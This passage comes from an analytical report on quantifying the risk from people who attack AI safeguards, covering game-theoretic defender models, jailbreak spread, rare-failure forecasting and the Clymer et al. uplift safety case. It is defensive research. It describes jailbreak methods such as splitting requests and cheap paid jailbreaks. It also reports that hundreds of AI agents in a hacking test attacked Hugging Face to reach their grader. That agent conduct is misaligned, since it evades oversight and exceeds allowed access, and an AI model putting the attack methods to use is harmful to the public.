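The solution is v_A = 1 and v_B = 5, the payoffs from the example. Two levels of coverage are enough because the defender has two basic actions, guarding A and guarding B. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that a defender with m actions can recover everything about a noisy attacker's payoffs that affects their choices from the exact frequencies of those choices under m suitably chosen mixed strategies. If the defender sees only individual choices, the number it must observe is proportional to m · log(mn/δ) / (ρε²), where n is the number of attacker actions, ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of failure and ρ is typically around 1/n. With perfect attackers, the number can grow exponentially in the worst case.

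Moderate noise is best for this purpose. With 1,000 attacks at a coverage of 0.48, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.09 when λ = 1. It rises to about 0.6 at λ = 0.1, where attackers choose almost at random. At λ = 5, the defender would expect only 0.08 attacks on A in 1,000, so it would learn little more than it would from a perfect attacker.

Wu and colleagues treat λ as known. From attackers' choices, a defender can infer only λ multiplied by the payoffs, so a defender who assumes half the true λ will estimate payoffs twice as large as the real ones. The method can also fail badly on a mixed population. Suppose 13% of attackers always choose A and 87% always choose B at any coverage between 1/6 and 2/3. The formula gives a difference of −1.9 at every coverage, and the only payoffs consistent with this are −1.9 for A and 1.9 for B. The defender would conclude that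 attackers dislike succeeding on A, even though 13% of them always choose it. The defender can at least treat such an absurd estimate as a sign that the population contains more than one type.

### What an AI provider would need to record

An AI provider has far more data than a coast guard or a national park, but each of these methods requires particular information in the logs, and usually some knowledge of what the provider's own safeguards were doing.

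| Method | What the logs would have to contain |
|---|---|
| COmPASS and MIDAS | Recent attacks, with the target and the coverage of every target at the time |
| PAWS-Learn | Several choices by each of some known attackers, and a fair sample of all other attacks |
| Sinha and colleagues' models | Attacks under many different levels of coverage |
| Balcan and colleagues' algorithms | Each attacker's type, or reliable checks for attacks on chosen targets |
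| Chen and colleagues' algorithm for totals | The number of attacks on every target in each round |
| Wu and colleagues' method | Repeated choices by one kind of attacker under several levels of coverage |

Attacks that succeed unnoticed are probably the most serious problem. PAWS-Learn assumes that the crimes rangers record are distributed much like the crimes that happen, but rangers can find snares only where they look. A provider that notices only the attacks its safeguards stop has the same problem. Suppose all attackers are type 2 with λ = 1 and the coverage of A is 1/6, so that half the attacks go to A. The safeguards stop one-sixth of the attacks on A and five-sixths of those on B, so A accounts for only 17% of the logged attacks. The provider would think few people were interested in A and might cut A's coverage further, which would hide even more of the attacks on it.

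If the provider knows its coverage, it can correct for this by counting each stopped attack on A as 6 attacks and each one on B as 1.2. The correction fails for a jailbreak that always works, because its attacks never appear in the logs. A random sample of conversations, read by people whether or not a classifier flagged them, would give better evidence. It would also suit Balcan and colleagues' second algorithm, which only has to check for attacks on one target at a time. But successful attacks may be so rare that even a large sample contains very few.

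A provider may not know whether a new account belongs to an attacker it has already seen. Haskell and colleagues can't recognise repeat offenders either, so they treat every incursion as the work of a new crew. An account's history links attacks to one person, much as a poacher's confession does, but the record ends when the provider bans the account, and the same person may return under another name. If one operation uses a hundred accounts, PAWS-Learn would count it as a hundred similar attackers. The provider would then be too confident that it knew the population, and its estimates could change suddenly when that operation stopped or changed its goal.

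A provider's updates change the game while it is still learning about attackers. A new classifier changes the coverage and a more capable model changes the payoffs, so data from old attacks describe an earlier version of the system. Attackers also need time to study a new defence before they can respond to it. Yang and colleagues assume that rangers keep the same plan for a period such as a month. Balcan and colleagues suggest an algorithm that, over T attacks, keeps each plan for roughly √T of them, or about 100 attacks out of 10,000. An AI provider can't always keep to such a schedule, because it may have to fix a newly reported jailbreak immediately.

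These updates could still be useful, because they supply the varied coverage that Sinha's and Wu's methods need. The provider would have to measure each version's coverage, record when each change took effect, and separate the effect of the safeguards from changes in who was attacking. If a new model and a new classifier launch on the same day, the share of attacks aimed at A might fall because the classifier works or because the launch attracted thousands of curious people who prefer B. Releasing the classifier first to a random half of accounts would help distinguish these explanations, as long as attackers couldn't move to accounts in the other half.

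## Many attempts and shared attacks

Most of the games described so far predict the loss from one attack. When attackers try many times and share what works, two populations of attackers with the same average success rate can pose very different problems for a defender.

### What an average success rate leaves out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

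1 − (1 − p)^N

At a success rate of 0.5%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 600 attempts the chance is about 95%.

This calculation assumes that all attackers are equally good. Suppose instead that 1% of attackers succeed half the time and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.5%. If 1,000 attackers make 100 attempts each, the defender should expect about 500 successes in either case, but the other figures differ.

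| With 100 attempts per attacker | Equal skill | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of attackers who ever succeed | 39% | 1% |
| Chance of any success among 10 attackers | 99% | 10% |
| Chance of any success among 1,000 attackers | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The average success rate, the share of attackers who succeed and the chance of any success are therefore three different quantities. A company that wants to limit rude jokes can use the average rate, because it cares about the total number of jokes. If one success could help someone build a biological weapon, a company needs to know the chance of any success.

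Rare skill is also easy to miss in testing. Ten testers drawn at random from the second population would have a 90% chance of including nobody skilled, and the company would then measure a success rate of zero. The company would need about 300 testers to have a 95% chance of including at least one skilled person. Recruiting testers for their skill avoids this problem, but their success rate is then a poor estimate of the average attacker's.

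If the skilled attackers publish what they found and it works equally well for everyone, the average success rate rises from 0.5% to 50%. This is an extreme case, but a handful of people also wrote the most widely effective attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection arena.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it after many repetitions. Success rates also vary among requests, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution. With this variation, extra attempts help less than the formula suggests, because the requests that the model has refused every time so far are mostly those with low success rates.

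### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

Suppose a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model's answers are partly random, so two queries that both failed in the test may have very different probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

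The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

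ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

where a is negative, so the score rises with n. The last step is to convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the fitted line puts the worst query in 100 at a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 at 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1.8, or 1.7% (about once in 60 tries), for the worst in 100,000. This forecast is possible even if no attack succeeded in the test.

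To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries seeking information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

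They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer, which is 1 − Π(1 − p_i). This formula extends the one for repeated attempts to queries with different probabilities. The chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

The main weakness is the assumption that queries after release resemble those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a test of a million prompts would probably miss a kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred such prompts. If that kind of prompt is unusually dangerous, the fitted line misses the risk the defender most needs to know about. The company whose ten testers include nobody skilled has the same problem.

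Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models. They propose training the model so that its common failures give better information about its rare ones, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model much less cut the error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The training still needs examples of the rare inputs, so it would probably do little about an attack nobody has thought of.

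Another difficulty is measuring very small probabilities in the first place. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

estimated p = (1/k) · Σ h(y_i) · P_original(y_i) / P_unsafe(y_i)

Here k is the number of answers, h(y_i) is 1 if answer y_i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the ratio compares how likely the two versions are to give that answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to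 get past the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attacker who keeps rephrasing is to succeed.

Outside testers usually can't build an unsafe version of a company's model. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of a series of less rare steps. For example, three steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of 0.001. The method works with as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

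### Evidence of copying

None of these forecasts allows for attackers who learn from one another. The online game Tensor Trust offers unusually direct evidence about such learning. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding an account, tried to trick the models guarding other accounts, and could read every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

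Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, but only 0.7% of those that had clearly failed. They used 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them. Texts that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks analysed and 23.2% of the successes.

Victims used the same information to repair their defences. Among breaches where the victim returned to the game within a week, within an hour 32% had led to a changed defence and 15% to an attack on someone else with a copy or close variant of the original attack. After a week, the figures were 78% and 45%. Once a victim had changed their defence, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points more than against other players. But in 73% of breaches the victim didn't come back within a week, and many of those accounts presumably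 stayed vulnerable.

Copying mostly made active attackers more effective. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used an attack they had received as their first. The result may not apply to fraud, where a person may already have a motive and lack only a method. Players also received working attacks automatically, while someone attacking a chatbot has to find them.

### Detectors and popular jailbreaks

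In 2023, people could easily find universal jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted them and voted on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used archived votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day. In the simulation, a novice picks jailbreak i with a probability proportional to v_i, its upvotes minus its downvotes. An experienced user picks it with a probability proportional to dv_i/dt, the rate at which v_i is rising. Negative values of either count as zero.

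Suppose one jailbreak has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices choose the older one 90% of the time, and experienced users choose the newer one just as often. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks a day, using the novices' rule about half the time and the experienced users' rule the rest. They added about 900 jailbreaks, most of them from online forums, and 19,650 harmless requests.

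A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using its own classifications of the past week's requests as labels. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and using labels from people did no better.

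Retraining worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the data. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, then checks whether the jailbreak also unlocks other harmful requests. This works on unfamiliar attacks because it depends on what the jailbreak does instead of how it is worded.

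The simulated attackers do not adapt to the detector, which probably makes the results too favourable. In Tensor Trust, people copied attacks that worked. If attackers on a real system did the same, they would switch from the jailbreaks that the detector blocks to those it misses, so its miss rate could rise far above 5.5%. Retraining the detector on its own labels might then raise the miss rate further, because the detector would label missed jailbreaks as harmless and each copy would add another mislabelled example to the training data.

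### Spread against repair

A simple equation describes this kind of copying. Suppose attackers occasionally compare results and tend to switch to whatever works better. If x is the share of attackers using a new attack, s_1 is its success rate and s_0 is the success rate of the attacks everyone else uses, then

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x) · (s_1 − s_0)

where r measures how quickly attackers compare and copy. This is a replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how successful strategies spread. Growth is slow at first, when there are few people to copy from, and slow again when almost everyone has switched.

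Suppose one attacker in 1,000 finds an attack that works 25% of the time, while the alternatives work 5% of the time. If r is 1 per day and every attacker makes one attempt a day, the damage depends heavily on when the defender repairs the weakness.

| Day of repair | Share of attackers using the new attack | Successes with it so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.6% | 19 |
| 28 | 21% | 298 |
| 42 | 82% | 2,119 |

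Waiting four weeks instead of two multiplies the successes by about 16. A partial repair may not stop the spread, because attackers compare the new attack with their alternatives. If the repair lowered the attack's success rate to 10%, the attack would still spread, but more slowly. It would stop spreading only if the rate fell below 5%. Good general defences can also make a new attack spread faster. If the alternatives worked only 1% of the time, attackers would have more reason to switch.

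The variation in repair times matters as well as the average. While few attackers use the attack, their number grows at a rate of g = r(s_1 − s_0), which is 0.2 per day here. A repair that always takes five days allows about 9 attacker-days of use, where one attacker-day is one person using the attack for a day. Now suppose the repair is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a rate of μ per day, however long the defender has already taken. The expected use is then

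1 / (μ − g)

if μ is greater than g, and infinite otherwise. With an average repair time of four days, μ is 0.25 and the expected use is 20 attacker-days. With an average of five days it is infinite, because a few very long delays give the attack time to grow enormously. A real population is finite, so the true figure would be too, but those few delays could still account for most of the harm. A firm deadline may therefore be worth more than a good average. The safety case from Clymer and colleagues has the developer patch every 24 hours, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak may benefit from only a few queries before it stops working.

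Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add two complications: the defender has to discover each weakness before repairing it, and discovered weaknesses wait in a queue. Their attackers attract others at rate λ and leave at rate θ after exploiting the weakness, so attacker numbers grow at rate λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per weakness is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

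where δ is the rate at which the defender discovers a weakness, μ is now the rate at which it can repair those in the queue, and γ is the rate at which new ones appear. Very fast repair can't make up for slow discovery.

In one example from Cosandal and colleagues, attacker numbers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and repair, after allowing for the queue, at 0.20. Each weakness is then exploited 34 times on average. They then suppose that AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, as well as the defender's rates of discovery and repair. Growth rises to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.50, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. The example keeps θ and γ fixed. If AI doubled those rates too, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would stay at 34. The result therefore depends on which activities AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues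 checked their formulas only against simulations.

### Population games and a real attack by AI agents

These equations keep the defender's behaviour fixed, but evolutionary security games let it change too. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) has one replicator equation for attackers and another for defenders. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) studies AI-assisted attack and defence when organisations interact mainly with their neighbours in a network.

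Mean-field games assume more foresight. Each member of a large population plans ahead in response to the population's overall behaviour, which results from everyone's plans. In Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan's *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (2015), computer owners decide whether to run a defence against an infection that an attacker controls. *Evolutionary, Mean-Field and Pressure-Resistance Game Modelling of Networks Security* (2018) combines this planning with imitation. These are theoretical models of computer security and provide no evidence about how people share jailbreaks.

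*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) compares such a game with a real attack by AI agents. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers to their tasks, but they believed the grader would check how they got those answers. Most wanted information about the grader or access to it.

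In Graber's simplest version, an agent gains from attacking when

π · (ψ + c) > (1 − π) · η

Here π is the agent's belief that the grader checks, ψ is how far one attacker can alter the record of what happened, c is how far the whole group can alter it, and η is the danger the agent sees in attacking. An agent attacks only if π exceeds η / (η + ψ + c). If ψ + c equals η, the threshold is one half. If nobody can alter the record, the threshold is 1, and even an agent that is almost sure the grader checks has no reason to attack.

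This version reproduced how many agents joined and when most of them did, but it missed the small, stable group that had been attacking for more than a day beforehand. To account for that group, Graber had to give agents different beliefs and include the discoveries they posted on the board.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. Graber attributes this to many agents reacting to the same public discoveries. The surge resembles contagion, but in the simplest version of the model an extra attacker makes waiting more attractive, because the attackers may find a method that everyone can use. A defender who fitted a replicator equation to such a surge would mistake a shared response to news for very fast copying.

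About a dozen agents made the important discoveries, and roughly 700 acted on them. Graber's game describes the agents who acted on the discoveries and takes the timing of the discoveries from the record. The replicator equation doesn't model discovery either, since an attack that nobody uses has a share of zero and stays there until someone invents it.

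## From red-team results to the risk from a population

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to estimate how much harm attackers will do with it. A red team usually provides an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. This rate is only a loose guide to the harm, which also depends on how many people attack, how long they keep trying and what they could have done without the model.

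### What a success rate leaves out

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that testers often don't specify what an attack success rate estimates. To do so, testers have to state how common each harmful goal is, what attackers can do, and what counts as success. They also need a judge, human or software, to decide whether each answer meets that standard. Comparing rates from tests that differ on these points is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

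A tester who counts only the best of 100 attempts at each request will report a much higher success rate than one who counts every attempt. The rate also depends on the judge. Feffer and colleagues used a single language model to judge all their attacks, so their rates are comparable with one another, but they acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different rates.

Even a carefully defined success rate usually leaves out time. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 works on each of two systems. On the first, an attempt takes a minute, so an attacker needs 100 minutes on average to succeed. On the second, every failure leads to a ban and opening a new account takes two days, so success takes more than six months on average. The second system would stop most people, despite having the same success rate.

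### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues' safety case, written with the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, measures safeguards by how much time they add for attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim was to connect test results to thresholds for releasing a model. Uplift here means the additional expected damage from making an AI assistant available. The safety case's model covers novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

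The first step is a red-team exercise, for which specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Each tester tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester got fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards.

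Real bans would interrupt the exercise, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the test period.

The other inputs come mainly from expert judgement and from tests of what the assistant can do without safeguards.

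| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| T | Time an attacker spends on an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant |
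| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered |

The yearly risk without the assistant, the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant, and the uplift are

R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of persistence. (The paper prints p_pre in the first equation, but its own definitions call for p_none.) The red-team results enter through a fourth equation:

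p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Without safeguards, a novice needs r/Q of working time to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer. The safeguards therefore shift the success curve to the right, and some attackers run out of time before their chance of success has risen much.

### A worked example

Suppose nobody could succeed without the assistant, so R_none is zero, and the safeguards delay every attacker by five weeks at the start. There are 100 attempts a year. Without safeguards, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time if it lasts 3 weeks, 10% if it lasts 8, 26% if it lasts 25 and 30% if it lasts 30.

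| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Success without safeguards | Expected successes | Weeks left after evasion | Success with safeguards | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 70 | 2% | 1.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 8 weeks | 25 | 10% | 2.5 | 3 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 30 weeks | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 25 | 26% | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | | 5.4 | | | 1.8 |

The safeguards prevent two-thirds of the successes, but they barely affect the five most persistent attackers, who account for 1.3 of the remaining 1.8. If the chance of success rises steadily between 8 and 25 weeks, it is about 21% at 20 weeks, so doubling the delay to ten weeks would only reduce the total from 1.8 to about 1.1.

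Persistent attackers lose more when the delay recurs. If safeguards took up half of every attacker's time, a 30-week attempt would include 15 productive weeks, and its chance of success would fall to about 17%. Frequent repairs can have this effect, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working has to find another. To measure this effect, Clymer and colleagues have the developer patch weaknesses during the exercise every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Otherwise, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it to get every request answered at once.

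The delay also varies between attackers, and using its average can be misleading. If the delay were equally likely to be zero or ten weeks, the average would still be five, but expected successes would be about 3.2 instead of 1.8, because half the attackers would lose no time. A developer should therefore calculate the risk from each tester's curve and then average the risks.

The equations can understate the risk from release when attackers could succeed without the assistant. If 3-week attempts succeeded 1% of the time with no assistant, the fourth equation would still put their chance of success with the safeguarded assistant at zero, because it treats all three weeks as spent on evasion. Releasing the assistant would then appear to prevent 0.7 successes a year. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but a cautious developer would assume that they go back to other methods, and would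 use the higher of p_none and p_post.

Those other methods now include other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers failed to reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. If two companies offered assistants that were equally easy to misuse, each could correctly claim that its own added no uplift, because attackers would otherwise use the other one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses this by assessing both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

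### When a universal jailbreak appears

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the assistant behave as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue at a faster rate. In the worked example, someone two weeks into an eight-week attempt has achieved nothing. If the jailbreak appears then, the remaining six weeks are all productive, and the chance of success rises from 2% to about 7%.

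With the paper's example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer in the safety case commits to correcting the problem within one month, by restricting access if necessary, so it would have time to respond.

The three-month figure depends on attempts being slow. In the worked example, if each success comes at the end of an attempt, the yearly rate of successes rises from 1.8 to 3.2 within three weeks of the jailbreak and to 5.2 within eight weeks. A developer with a threshold of three successes a year would cross it before the month was over. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if an attacker can do large-scale harm within days, and leave such threats for future work.

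The month before the repair also starts only when the developer identifies the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had already circulated privately for ten weeks, a repair a month after its discovery would come too late even with the paper's settings. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attack, though a well-publicised one might encourage more to try.

### Do testers represent attackers?

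The safety case relies on testers being more capable, on average, than individual novices. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, and pays members of the public only for requests they fulfil. Testers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. They also learn how well each answer scored, while a novice might spend weeks following a wrong answer without realising it. These conditions should make the measured delay shorter than a typical novice would face.

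A comparison of averages isn't enough when the population is large and a few attackers are unusually skilled. Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people will look for weaknesses after release, including some who mean no harm but share what they find. They therefore have the red team keep working throughout deployment and follow what people post online.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that the choice of testers matters a great deal. The company's bug bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and Anthropic reports an average of more than 100 active participants a month. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Estimating the delay from the bounty alone would probably overstate it for attackers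 as skilled as the institute's team.

Using the best testers creates the opposite problem. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours by late 2025. If the safeguards in the worked example delayed every attacker by only a few hours, expected successes would stay close to 5.4. But novices might need weeks for the same task, and the developer would then have greatly underestimated its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn that assumptions this cautious can lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

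The choice of novices is also open to question. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill at orchestrating attacks now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors more than technical skill does. A tester hired for skill at jailbreaking may be no better than a novice at organising several AI agents to carry out a long operation. State programmes and criminal groups would need separate estimates of persistence and chance of success.

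### Other assumptions

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious inputs. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The model fixes the number of attempts and how long each one lasts. Although the paper describes safeguards as dissuading attackers, in its equations the same people attack for the same time and achieve less. In the worked example, persistent attackers make no progress for five weeks and then continue for another 25. If half of them gave up during those five weeks, expected successes would fall from 1.8 to 1.15. A capable assistant could also attract people who would never have tried without it. With 50% more attempts in the same proportions, expected successes would rise to 2.7. A developer can allow for this by raising a, but can't learn from red-teaming how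 far to raise it.

The model also treats attempts as independent. This assumption doesn't affect the expected number of successes as long as each attempt's probability is right, but it affects how they are spread over time. With independent attempts, the worked example has about an 87% chance of at least one success each year. Suppose instead that the safeguards work perfectly in two years out of three and fail completely in the other. The long-run average is still 1.8 successes a year, but two of the three years have none and the other has 5.4 on average. A government preparing for disasters would plan differently for the two cases. If attackers share a jailbreak, that also raises other attackers' chances of success, so the model's average would be too low.

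The model counts only the time an attacker spends, so it treats a ban as a delay. This underestimates safeguards that frighten people or get them arrested, since an arrest ends an attempt. The FAR.AI test shows that the model can also overestimate safeguards, because attackers may be able to pay to get past them. A novice with several thousand dollars would presumably pay $300 to save five weeks.

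Some people may not have to evade the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them lacked adequate screening. A red team testing the public product would not have found this gap. If a tenth of the attackers in the worked example had access without safeguards, expected successes would rise from 1.8 to about 2.2.

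Finally, the model assumes that attackers want the same information in the same order with or without safeguards, though both they and the testers may reword their requests. In the AI Security Institute's tests of help with fraud, splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts worked better than asking directly, although the answers were still of little practical use. An attacker who skipped the most heavily guarded questions and looked up those answers elsewhere would lose less time than the testers' curves suggest.

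### Comparison with a security game

The uplift model resembles a Bayesian security game in that the length of an attempt acts as the attacker's type, and f_T gives the share of each type in the population. But attackers in the uplift model all follow the same route to harm however well the developer protects it, whereas each type in a security game chooses the best target after seeing the defence.

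To see what this leaves out, suppose the worked example had a second route with no safeguards, where attempts are half as likely to succeed as on the unprotected first route. Nobody uses the second route until the developer adds safeguards to the first. After that, each type of attacker compares the two routes.

| Length of attempt | Success on the first route | Success on the second route | Better route | Expected successes |
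|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0% | 1% | Second | 0.7 |
| 8 weeks | 2% | 5% | Second | 1.25 |
| 30 weeks | 26% | 15% | First | 1.3 |

If a success does equal damage on either route, the expected total is 3.25 successes instead of 1.8. The safeguards still help, but they lose about 40% of their benefit because the less persistent attackers switch to the second route. The developer couldn't have discovered this from past attacks, since nobody used the second route while the first was open.

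Clymer and colleagues handle the problem outside the equations. Their safety case includes a separate claim, supported by expert judgement, that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold by only one route. Where there are many routes, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or similar to harmless ones, reasoning that users who can't unlock those probably can't unlock the rest. This argument would be hard to make for a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse, and each area would include several routes.

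### Use in 2026

Anthropic's February report discusses many of the same quantities for chemical and biological weapons. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It repeats an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February, the company knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.

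The uplift model's results depend heavily on the first of these expectations. If attackers in the worked example made progress only on days when a jailbreak was available, a 30-week attempt would contain three to six productive weeks, and its chance of success would fall from 30% to between 2% and about 7%. But if an attacker could ask every question on a single day with a working jailbreak and then work from the answers, the safeguards would hardly matter. Anthropic considers this approach less likely to succeed but acknowledges that it is uncertain about this. Clymer and colleagues exclude the approach by assuming that extra requests on the same day bring no meaningful benefit.

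Estimates of p_none and p_pre are also hard to obtain. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. Anthropic ran such a trial, giving participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. But every plan had critical failures, and a score for a written plan isn't the probability that someone could carry it out. Anthropic finds it hard to translate such results into real risk, partly because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are and experts disagree about the importance of hands-on experience.

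Anthropic's August report did estimate probabilities for a different threat, well-resourced groups developing new biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz describes the estimates as a 1–10% chance that each group makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the group then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. For ten such groups, these figures multiply to a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, and tests of safeguards could narrow only the part of that range that comes from the chance of success.

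## How much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses

A developer has to decide how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do, and how much on repairing the ones that attackers find first. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) first work out when repeated testing and repair will eventually stop every attack, then treat the spending as a Stackelberg game.

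### Clearing a fixed set of attacks

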